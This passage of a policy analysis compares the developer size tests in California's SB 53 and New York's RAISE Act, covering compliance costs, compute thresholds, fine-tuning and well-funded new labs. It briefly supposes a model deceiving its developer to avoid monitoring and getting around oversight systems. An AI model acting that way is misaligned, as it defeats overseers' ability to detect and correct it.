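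Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study that supported the European Commission's impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, estimated that setting up a quality-management system for AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures are only a rough guide to a frontier developer's costs, because they concerned providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A frontier developer has harder risks to assess and pays its staff far more, so its costs could easily be several times higher.

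For illustration, suppose that a developer in SB 53's upper tier employs five people on compliance at $400,000 each, including overheads, and pays outside testers another $1 million. Its bill is $3 million a year. That is 3% of a $100 million training run, which supports the objection that a public report is cheap beside the cost of the model it describes. Compared with revenue, the burden depends heavily on the size of the company:

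| Annual revenue | $3 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 30% |
| $100 million | 3% |
| $500 million | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% |

The cost of writing a safety framework doesn't rise much with revenue, so it weighs most on the smallest companies, which is a fair argument for a size test. On these assumptions, though, most of the relief goes to companies with less than $100 million in revenue. A company with $300 million in revenue would pay 1% of it, which is not a severe burden.

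Anthropic argued in its letter that the bill would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. The four companies had already paid for most of the work. A new developer would have to hire people, design tests and decide how to act on the results before its first release. Compliance that is cheap for established developers may therefore be expensive for a newcomer, and the size test protects newcomers from that expense.

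SB 53 gives a developer a lot of control over its own compliance costs. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, the bill sets no standard for the content of the framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A small company could write a short framework with modest commitments and keep to it. That framework would compare poorly with a competitor's, but it might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The argument that compliance would burden small developers is therefore weaker for SB 53 than it would have been for SB 1047, which required audits and the ability to shut a model down.

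Penalties are part of the cost too, and the Legislature had another way to reduce them. The July amendments capped the fine at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and gave a first offender 30 days to correct the mistake without a fine. The September text replaced this scale with a single maximum of $1 million and removed the 30-day correction period. Under the new penalties, a small company could reasonably have feared a ruinous fine for a late document if the Legislature had not left small companies out of the penalty section. Keeping the July scale would have protected them from such fines while leaving them with the full duties.

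### How many models will exceed 10^26 operations

Forecasts show the number of models above the compute threshold rising quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that 45 to 148 models would pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval), with more models passing it each year than the year before. Epoch AI, in *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), projected about ten by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

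The forecasts are counts of models, while a size test concerns companies. If ten large companies each released five models a year above the compute threshold, they would produce 150 in three years without any new developer crossing it. The forecasts therefore support the claim that the threshold will cover more models, but they don't establish that it will cover smaller firms.

The stronger evidence that the threshold could come to cover smaller firms is that the largest models are likely to far exceed it. The committee cited a projection from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by nearly 100 experts, that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A model using 100 times as much would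 reach 2 × 10^27, or 20 times the threshold, and one using 10,000 times as much would reach 2,000 times the threshold. The level that Wiener's July text described as the current frontier would then be far behind the largest models, and smaller companies could afford to train at it.

If the cost of computation halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost $25 million in 2029. The hypothetical $3 million compliance cost would then rise from 3% to 12% of the cost of the run. A size test keeps small developers out of the upper tier without further action by the Legislature.

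This may be the best reason for having a size test, but the committee didn't give it. It discussed falling training costs only as a reason to keep the definitions under review, and it drew almost the opposite conclusion. As training becomes more efficient, it wrote, the compute needed to build a model "capable of catastrophic harm may decline". Better training methods let a developer get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 may be both cheaper and more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. The trend is therefore a reason for the state to exempt more companies, but also to watch them more closely.

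A supporter of the exemption could reply that it should be judged by how much risk the smaller developer's model adds. By 2029, much larger models will have been on sale for years. If those models can already give a certain kind of dangerous help, another model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did, and banks, hospitals and governments will have had time to prepare. This reply works if the larger models are widely available and the smaller developer's safeguards are about as good. But if the large developers have blocked the dangerous uses and the small one has not, the reply fails because the small developer's model may be the easiest source of that help.

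### Revenue and danger

Anthropic stated the fourth premise most plainly in its letter, praising the bill for exempting smaller companies "that are less likely to develop powerful models". Smaller companies are generally less likely to do so because powerful models are expensive. But SB 53's compute test already exempts every company that hasn't trained a very large model. The revenue test affects only companies that have, so it no longer matters how unlikely they were to do it.

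The Chamber of Commerce and its allies cited DeepSeek as a small company with a potentially risky model. The example is an argument against the compute threshold rather than the $500 million revenue threshold, because on its published figures DeepSeek's V3 used far fewer than 10^26 operations, and California's law would not cover it whatever the company's revenue. An argument against the revenue threshold would need a company with modest sales and a model above 10^26 operations.

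For such a company, revenue is a weak indicator of risk. A developer with $5 billion in sales usually has far more users than one with $5 million, so more people can misuse its model, more businesses depend on it, and a fault will do more damage before anyone corrects it. If the harms at issue were bad advice or wrongful denials of credit, sales would be a reasonable guide to the total harm.

SB 53 addresses harms that can occur even when a developer has few customers or little revenue. A single customer could use a model to make a biological weapon, and a thief could copy the weights of a model that has no customers. If a developer gives its model away, millions of people can use it without the developer earning any revenue.

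The connection is weakest for models that a company uses internally. In both July and September, the committee argued that assessments of internal use were important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". A model has earned nothing at that stage. Yet the September text requires reports on internal use only from companies above the revenue threshold, and the committee didn't comment on the conflict.

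A small developer's model could be riskier than a similar model from a large developer. A company with 40 employees may have nobody whose main job is security, and it may be in a hurry to release something before its money runs out. Requiring it to publish a framework would reveal that it lacks security staff, which the lower tier's short report doesn't, though it wouldn't fix the shortage.

The lower tier still partly addresses these concerns. Under the July amendments, a company with $90 million in revenue would not have had to report a catastrophe to California. The September text required it to report one, but set no fine for failing to do so.

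The bill's supporters defended the exemption for smaller companies as a judgment about present conditions. In a finding that the committee kept in July, the Legislature warned that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation might then be necessary.

### Whether a size line discourages growth

Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop above it. They estimated that the laws acted like a 2.3% tax on labor and cost France 3.4% of gross domestic product in their main case, where wages could not fall freely, or 0.9% if wages could.

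SB 53's revenue threshold is unlikely to have a similar effect. The French rules raised the cost of each additional worker for thousands of ordinary firms that grow by a few people at a time, while crossing $500 million brings a mostly fixed cost for a handful of companies that hope to double or triple their sales in a year. If a developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, $6 million in extra sales covers a $3 million compliance bill. Staying below the threshold would make financial sense only if its revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $506 million. Even then, it would have to turn away customers it wanted to keep for the following year.

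A company near the revenue threshold could more easily change when it books revenue than change its business, for example by delaying a contract from December to January. That might postpone the upper-tier duties by a year, but a growing company would probably cross the threshold the next year anyway.

The tiers also mean that a frontier developer takes on fewer new duties when it crosses the revenue threshold. Under the July amendments, a frontier developer whose revenue passed $100 million would have gone from no duties to all of them. Under the final text, a frontier developer must already meet the lower-tier duties before its revenue passes $500 million.

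The French evidence is a better warning about the compute threshold. A developer can choose to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 by cutting its training run by about a tenth, and the resulting model would probably be only slightly worse. If the company had never trained a larger one, it would have no duties in either tier, whatever its revenue. This is unlikely to appeal to a company competing to build the best model, because that takes far more than 10^26 operations. It could appeal to a large company from another industry that wants one good model and wants to avoid a new regulator.

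## What the tests mean for startups and well-funded new developers

Most AI startups never train a large model. They build software that sends customers' requests to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another big developer. Neither SB 53 nor either version of the RAISE Act imposes developer duties on such a company, however large its sales become, because it has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

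The same is true of a startup that trains a modest model of its own. A model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens of training data takes about 9 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The startup could train a thousand such models and stay outside both acts, since each model's operations count separately.

Mondaq expected startups and early-stage companies to fall outside the RAISE Act both before and after the amendments. That is right for nearly all of them, but it is less clear for startups that modify very large open models and for new laboratories that raise billions of dollars to train their own.

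### Fine-tuning a model that is already above 10^26

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and train it further. Some of these models are very large. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October 2026, a day before the startup Reflection AI released the 501-billion-parameter Beam.

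The training compute of Muse Spark Open is unknown. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training it on about 20 trillion tokens would have taken 10^26 operations. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model that used 40 billion per token would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the same total.

Suppose an open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a startup uses another 10^23 to fine-tune it to answer medical questions. Two definitions in SB 53, both repeated in the amended RAISE Act, determine whether the startup is now a frontier developer.

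The original training run counts toward the medical model's compute total, so the model is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the startup has used a thousandth of that amount.

If the original developer's computation counted as the startup's own, the second condition would be pointless, because everyone who trained a frontier model would meet it automatically. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect.

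The better reading is that the earlier training does not count against the startup. The state can reply that it does, because the second condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. But the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, also support the startup, since they describe a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

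The opposite reading would also cover a very large number of people. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. If Llama had been above the threshold, each person who made one would have been a frontier developer with a duty to report incidents. Many of them could not have found out whether they were covered, because developers seldom publish how much compute they used for training.

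The table compares the two readings. "Own compute" counts only what the startup used, and "whole model" includes the original developer's training.

| Operations in the open model | Operations the startup adds | Frontier developer, counting own compute? | Frontier developer, counting the whole model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No | No |
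| 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows a weakness in the better reading. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26, so no one is its frontier developer. Pistillo and Villalobos warned about a similar gap in a 2023 federal executive order that used the same threshold. A developer could train a model to just below the line, then train it further and call that fine-tuning. SB 53's rule on adding up compute closes that gap when one developer does all the training, but not clearly when two unrelated companies each do part.

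A separate threshold for fine-tuning could deal with this. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that about 14.4% more compute would reduce a language model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement statistically distinguishable from noise. Ordinary fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of the original training compute. The vetoed SB 1047 had a fixed threshold instead. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

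For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, both rules set the same threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $25 million at the prices used earlier. The medical startup is at one three-hundredth of that. California dropped the fine-tuning threshold from SB 53 and New York never adopted one, so the startup has to rely on an argument about the words "has used".

If a small startup lost that argument, it would have only the lower-tier duties, and neither act sets a fine for neglecting them. A careful company could publish a model card anyway. The broad reading would be far more expensive for a bank with $50 billion in revenue that fine-tuned the same model for its call centers. The bank would become a large frontier developer and have to write a safety framework and file a registration, even though the fine-tuning might have cost it $100,000.

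New York's original spending test would have spared both of them, since neither had spent anywhere near $100 million on training.

### Four invented developers

A developer that trains its own frontier model can count as large under one size test but not the other. The four companies below have no affiliates. Revenue is for the preceding calendar year, and each run's cost is its compute cost as defined in the original RAISE Act.

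- Developer A has raised $2 billion from investors and has no revenue. It has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations for $150 million.
- Developer B has $300 million in revenue and has trained such a model for $90 million.
- Developer C has $600 million in revenue and has trained no frontier model.
- Developer D has $600 million in revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for $80 million.

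| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower tier | Large developer |
| B | Lower tier | Not covered |
| C | Not covered | Not covered |
| D | Upper tier | Not covered |

Developer A counts as large only under New York's original test, and Developer D only under California's, so neither test is a stricter version of the other. When New York adopted California's test, it excluded A and covered D instead.

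Developer B has revenue and a frontier model, but it is not a large developer in either state. It is $200 million short of California's revenue threshold and $10 million short of New York's original cost threshold. A slightly longer training run would have made it a large developer in New York but not in California, where the length of a run makes no difference once it has passed 10^26 operations.

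Developer D could have trained ten such models, for $800 million in total, without coming under the original New York act, because no single model cost enough to count.

Neither test includes money in the bank, which is what distinguishes Developer A from an ordinary startup. If the upper-tier duties cost an illustrative $3 million a year, annual compliance would cost Developer A 0.15% of the money it has raised and Developer D 0.5% of its revenue. If a size test is meant to find the companies that can afford to comply, A is at least as good a candidate as D.

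### Safe Superintelligence

The real company closest to Developer A is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024. In October 2025, Transformer used SSI as an example of a developer that New York's spending test would probably cover but most of SB 53 would not.

SSI has since raised much more money without selling anything. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, and that Nvidia had just invested an undisclosed amount. In October, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cited The Economist's figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion and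 the staff at just over 50, and quoted an investor's claim that a first model would appear within days, at the start of September. In November, Newcomer's *The AI 100* still listed SSI among the laboratories without a public product.

SSI said that Nvidia's money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months", but it has not published its training compute, so it is unclear whether the increase would take it past the threshold of 10^26 operations. A laboratory with 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, could do about 8 × 10^24 operations in a 90-day run. With ten times as many chips, it could do 8 × 10^25, still below the threshold. A laboratory that started with 5,000 chips would go from 4 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 and become a frontier developer. SSI could certainly afford a run of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $83 million, or roughly 1% of the money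 it has raised.

It may not have done so yet. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), Sutskever argues that AI has moved from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research", in which progress depends more on new ideas than on extra chips and data. But in July the company announced that its research had become worth scaling.

If SSI has begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, SSI is a frontier developer in California's lower tier. Nvidia's $5 billion is less than a sixth of SSI's $32 billion valuation, so Nvidia is probably not an affiliate whose revenue would count.

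Transformer's comparison needs a qualification, because both versions of the RAISE Act require some link between the model and New York. Globes places SSI's offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. A laboratory that trains its model outside New York and lets nobody there use it may fall outside the law, whichever size test applies. The spending test would have covered SSI only once some part of its work involved New York. California, SSI's home state, has never had a spending test for developers.

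### Other new laboratories

Reflection AI is a better test of New York's choice because it is based there. Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) mentions agreements with several federal agencies and billion-dollar deals for computing power. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) names SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius as the suppliers. Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025 at an $8 billion valuation, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, and has discussed raising another $2.5 billion at $25 billion. Its revenue is not public.

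Reflection has published enough about Beam for a rough estimate of its training compute. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that the model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and that its reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the reinforcement learning would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

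This figure is probably too high, because chips are idle for much of reinforcement learning. The model made just over 100 million attempts at its training tasks. If each attempt averaged 100,000 tokens, and each token took eight operations per parameter (two to generate it and six to learn from it), reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10^24 operations. The original training run adds about 4 × 10^24 if Reflection used 30 trillion tokens. On either estimate, Beam is well below the 10^26 threshold and does not make Reflection a frontier developer. A startup can fine-tune Beam without worrying about the threshold.

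Reflection's next model could pass the compute threshold. A billion dollars buys about 330 million chip-hours at $3 each, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Spending a tenth of that, about $100 million, on one model would be enough to pass the threshold. If the cost came out slightly higher, New York's original test would have made Reflection a large developer, but the amended test depends on its revenue.

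| Laboratory | Funding | Revenue | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion to $8 billion | None | Unknown |
| Reflection AI | At least $2 billion | Not public | Beam: probably below 3 × 10^25; later models unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | At least $2 billion | Not public; sells a fine-tuning service | Unknown |
| Flapping Airplanes | About $1.2 billion | Nothing on sale | Unknown |

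Thinking Machines Lab was founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Singh gives its valuation as $12 billion and describes its product, Tinker, as a platform for customers to fine-tune models. Tinker raises the same question as the medical startup, but with a second company involved. Thinking Machines supplies the computers, but the customer chooses the data and the goal, so the customer is probably the one that "has used" the computing power, just as a company that rents chips from Amazon trains its own model.

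Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in its latest round after raising $180 million in January, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It is looking for ways to train models with less data and less compute. If it succeeds, it may build a powerful model without approaching 10^26 operations. It would then be exempt under the compute test, and a different size test wouldn't change that. A different size test might not affect AMI Labs either, because its models might not be general enough to count as foundation models. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised about $1 billion in March to build systems that understand the physical world.

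### What is missing below the revenue line

A laboratory like Developer A could finish training a frontier model in March and spend the next year using it to write software and run experiments. Because it sells nothing and lets no outsider use the model, it would not have to produce a transparency report, a safety framework or summaries of internal use.

The framework would have been useful even though the model has no customers. SB 53's list of required contents includes several that concern a model before its release:

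- how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or unauthorized changes, including by its own staff;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it.

A large developer must publish its approach to each of these and then follow it. If its framework requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, and an engineer copies them without that approval, the company has broken the law. Developer A can have the same rule, a weaker one or none, and neither the public nor the state will know which.

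California would have received the internal-use summaries in June, September and December. They are confidential and the state can't use them to order a company to stop, but officials can learn from them what the company itself has found. The state can also learn about a laboratory that sells its models from customers, outside researchers and the transparency report, while the summaries would be almost the only regular source on a laboratory that only trains models.

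Incident reports don't fill the gap, because a developer can report only the incidents it discovers, and developers in the lower tier have no duty to look for them. If a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, a company with no one assigned to check its logs may never find out.

The gap is even larger for theft. If someone steals the weights of Developer A's model and nobody is hurt, neither current law treats the theft as a critical safety incident. A large developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident either, but unlike Developer A, it has to publish its security practices and follow them.

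Employees are the most promising remaining source of information. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no rule. But a laboratory with 50 researchers may have no safety staff. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, mainly when they report a violation of the law, and a small developer doesn't break the law by not writing a framework.

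The ban on misleading statements gives such companies a reason to say less about safety. SSI says on its website that it will keep safety ahead of capabilities, according to Singh. If SSI is a frontier developer, a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would be unlawful, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a detailed voluntary framework would risk more violations than one that published nothing. The act sets no fine for a small developer in this situation, so the deterrent is weak, but saying nothing is still safer legally.

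Investors with billions at stake can demand far more than a summary of a risk assessment. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting "rare access" to the company's secret research. But investors have no duty to pass on what they learn, and one that also sells chips to the company has reasons to want the training to continue.

### Reasons for leaving these developers in the lower tier

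Few companies are affected. Singh, again citing The Economist, reports that founders had set up 29 new research laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories had released a commercial product. If SSI's $8 billion is part of that total, the other 28 have raised an average of about $540 million each, and a single run of 10^26 operations would use a large share of that. Several are trying to avoid large runs. There may be two or three laboratories with a frontier model and no revenue, or none yet.

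The group is growing, however. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) found at least nine AI companies that had reached valuations above $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, most of them without products or revenue. Some make robots and one makes mechanical hands, so the list is a poor guide to how many will train frontier models. It does show that investors will fund companies on their founders' reputations long before they have any sales, so revenue is a bad measure of such companies' resources.

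The small number of companies is also a reason to cover them, because exempting them saves the industry very little. If five laboratories each paid $3 million a year for the upper-tier duties, the total would be $15 million, less than 0.1% of the money that the 29 have raised. The exemption is easier to defend for Developer B, which has revenue but perhaps no billion-dollar reserve, or for a laboratory that has spent most of its funding on one training run.

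Supporters of the two-tier structure can also point out that a new laboratory with a frontier model still has the lower-tier duties. Those duties matter more when other people use the model than when the laboratory keeps it to itself.

The best part of the defense is that a successful company will enter the upper tier as its sales grow, without any decision by the state. Even with the lag in the revenue test, a developer with a popular product won't stay below the threshold for long. Acquisition by a large company has the same effect. Globes has reported that SSI declined an acquisition offer from Meta. If SSI had accepted and had already trained a frontier model, Meta's revenue would have made SSI a large frontier developer.

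This mechanism depends on sales. Revenue comes about a year late for an ordinary software startup, but some laboratories don't plan to sell anything for years. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". If it keeps to that plan, it will do all its most consequential training before it earns any revenue, and the revenue test will place it in the upper tier only after that work is finished.

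### OpenAI in 2022

OpenAI had little revenue when it built an important model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Press reports put the company's 2022 revenue at about $28 million, less than 6% of SB 53's threshold.

GPT-4 would not have made OpenAI a frontier developer under today's laws. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so neither size test would have applied. Even at the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26. The comparison is useful only with a hypothetical compute threshold of 10^25, which would have been close to the frontier at the time.

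With that change, SB 53 would have put OpenAI in the lower tier throughout 2022 and 2023. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, but a nonprofit board controlled the company, so Microsoft's revenue probably wouldn't have counted. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $1.6 billion by the end of 2023. It had probably booked more than $500 million that year, so it would have entered the upper tier in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release and about 17 months after the model finished training.

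The spending test might not have covered OpenAI either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, but New York's original act counted only the compute cost of the final training run, at published cloud prices. Stanford University's AI Index estimated GPT-4's training compute at about $78 million. By that estimate, OpenAI would have fallen below New York's spending threshold too, unless the legislature had lowered it along with the required number of operations.

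The laws would therefore have covered OpenAI automatically, but only after GPT-4 had become one of the most widely used AI models in the world. The internal-use reports they require would have been most informative in the seven months between the end of training and the release, when OpenAI and outside experts were testing what the model could do. OpenAI voluntarily published a long account of those tests in March 2023, on the day the model went on sale.

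## Other measures of developer size and how the thresholds can change

California's revenue test leaves out laboratories that have billions in funding but no sales. New York's original spending test left out companies with large revenue and a training run that cost less than $100 million. A test that a developer can meet through either revenue or research spending would cover many developers of both kinds. Anthropic has twice proposed such a test.

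### A test met by revenue or research spending

Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 had suggested, as examples, annual revenue of about $100 million or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Its next version was more definite. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommended covering a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and meets one of two conditions:

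- it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue derived from AI, a figure that would rise with inflation;
- it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, gives the same test. In eleven months, the company had multiplied its suggested revenue figure by five and left the spending figure at $1 billion. The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it would cover a model like GPT-4.

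Counting only AI revenue would change the result for a supermarket chain that trains one large model, because its grocery sales put it in California's upper tier but wouldn't count under Anthropic's test. AI revenue is harder to calculate than total revenue, though. If a software company earns $2 billion from subscriptions that include an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of each subscription is AI revenue. This problem hardly matters for Google or Microsoft, which spend far more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

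Anthropic's framework has a single tier, so a developer that met neither condition would have no obligations under it. SB 53 would still require that developer to report incidents and publish a short transparency report. Adding the spending condition to SB 53's upper tier would therefore do more good than replacing the whole law with the framework.

Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", referring to a test that includes $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED responded that a handful of startups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital. WIRED's argument is more convincing for the spending condition.

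### Which of the missing developers it would catch

Adding the $1 billion spending condition to SB 53 would change the outcome only for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The number of chips a developer runs is a rough guide to whether it would meet the condition. At $3 an hour, running one chip all year costs about $26,000, so $1 billion pays for about 38,000 chips for a year. A developer with 50,000 chips would spend about $1.3 billion on computing alone and enter the upper tier. One with 10,000 chips would spend about $260 million and stay out unless its other research costs exceeded about $740 million.

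Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with $7 billion to $8 billion in funding, is the new laboratory most likely to qualify, though it doesn't disclose its spending. Reflection AI would have to spend, in a single year, half of the $2 billion it raised in 2025. Flapping Airplanes would have to spend about 85% of all the money it has raised, and it is trying to use less computing than its rivals. The average new laboratory, with about $540 million in funding, couldn't reach $1 billion without raising more.

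Anthropic would have qualified a year earlier under a spending condition. Its 2024 revenue was below SB 53's revenue threshold, but the press reported that it lost billions of dollars in cash that year, so it very probably spent more than $1 billion on research. If the act had applied in 2025 with a spending condition, Anthropic would have been in the upper tier all year.

The condition would have made no difference to OpenAI in 2022. According to press reports, it lost about $540 million that year on very little revenue, so its total costs were well under $1 billion. It would have met neither of Anthropic's conditions, even with the compute threshold at 10^25.

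### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law could also cover developers based on research spending alone, with no compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a frontier AI law should cover large developers based on the characteristics of the company rather than those of its individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the preceding calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration. Counting planned spending would remove the revenue test's delay, because the law would cover a laboratory in the year it began to spend heavily.

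Their case against compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such a model does better on many tasks when it spends longer computing its answer, and training compute doesn't include that computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If ability comes increasingly from computation during use, or from more efficient training methods, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

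Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and lawmakers have to decide whether the operations used to write it count. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, it is unclear whether to count the repeated part twice. A model that keeps learning after release would make training harder to distinguish from use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they worry that each state would answer them differently and that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

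A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. The public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models.

They argue for regulating the company because some of the worst failures are not specific to any one model. Spies could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful model. A firm could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that approves risky decisions. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates partly by size because their products change quickly and a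 lapse anywhere in the firm can make a sound product risky. Drug regulators approve each product separately, which suits an industry where a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

SB 53 is already partly a company-based law, because a large developer's framework has to cover security and internal governance as well as model testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan described a statute with a model test and company-wide duties as a possible "sensible, intermediate step". But SB 53's duties concern frontier models. If OpenAI releases a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the act doesn't require a transparency report for it, however capable it is. A rule based on the company could require one.

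A threshold on spending for general-purpose AI research would also address most of the California working group's concern about covering firms from other industries. For example, a carmaker that spends $3 billion on driving software would not meet the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based threshold to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Since then, the biggest developers have mostly stayed the same, but founders have set up dozens of well-funded laboratories in two years, and Anthropic's own revenue figure lasted less than a year.

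### Problems with a spending threshold

Research spending is harder to audit than revenue because the same chips can train models and serve customers. A developer might pay $1.5 billion a year for computing and $200 million for researchers. If it uses half of the computing for research, its research spending is $950 million, which is below the threshold. If it uses 60%, the total is $1.1 billion, which is above it. The company could measure the split from its own logs, but it would still have to classify borderline work, such as a finished model writing code for the research team.

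The difficulty is limited because the spending condition matters only for companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A laboratory with no customers uses no computing to serve them, so nearly all its spending is on research. Outsiders can also estimate a rough ceiling on that spending from press reports of the laboratory's funding. For example, a laboratory that has raised $600 million and borrowed nothing can't have spent $1 billion.

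Accounting rules create another gap. A laboratory that buys $1.2 billion of chips normally spreads the cost over several years, which would be $240 million a year over five years. The 2026 framework refers only to spending on research and development, so it's unclear which of the two figures would count. Anthropic's 2025 proposal avoided this problem by mentioning capital spending alongside research.

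A group of companies could stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among them. If a parent pays $900 million for computing and its laboratory pays $200 million in salaries, neither exceeds $1 billion alone. SB 53's affiliate rule would combine the two amounts, but the scope provisions in Anthropic's framework have no such rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to disregard artificial corporate structures, including banking law's common-control tests, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. But those tests don't help when a cloud company owns 15% of a laboratory and sells it computing at a steep discount, because the cloud company lowers the laboratory's spending without controlling it. New York's original law addressed such discounts by valuing computing at published market prices.

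The largest weakness is how high the threshold is. A developer with no revenue that spends $150 million on one training run and $300 million on experiments and salaries has research costs of $450 million, less than half the threshold. New York's original test would have covered that developer. At the prices used earlier, a laboratory could train several frontier models in a year and remain below the threshold.

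A $1 billion spending threshold is too high if the purpose is to find companies that can afford to comply. The $3 million compliance cost assumed earlier is 0.3% of $1 billion, compared with 0.6% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Lowering the spending threshold to $500 million would make the two percentages equal. This would probably add only a few companies, because the compute test would still apply first.

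Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that any threshold for large developers will miss dangerous models if the ability to build them spreads widely. They say they have no very good answer for companies that trail the frontier, but suggest protecting critical infrastructure against misuse. They argue that the leading developers would need special attention even then.

### Illinois and Utah

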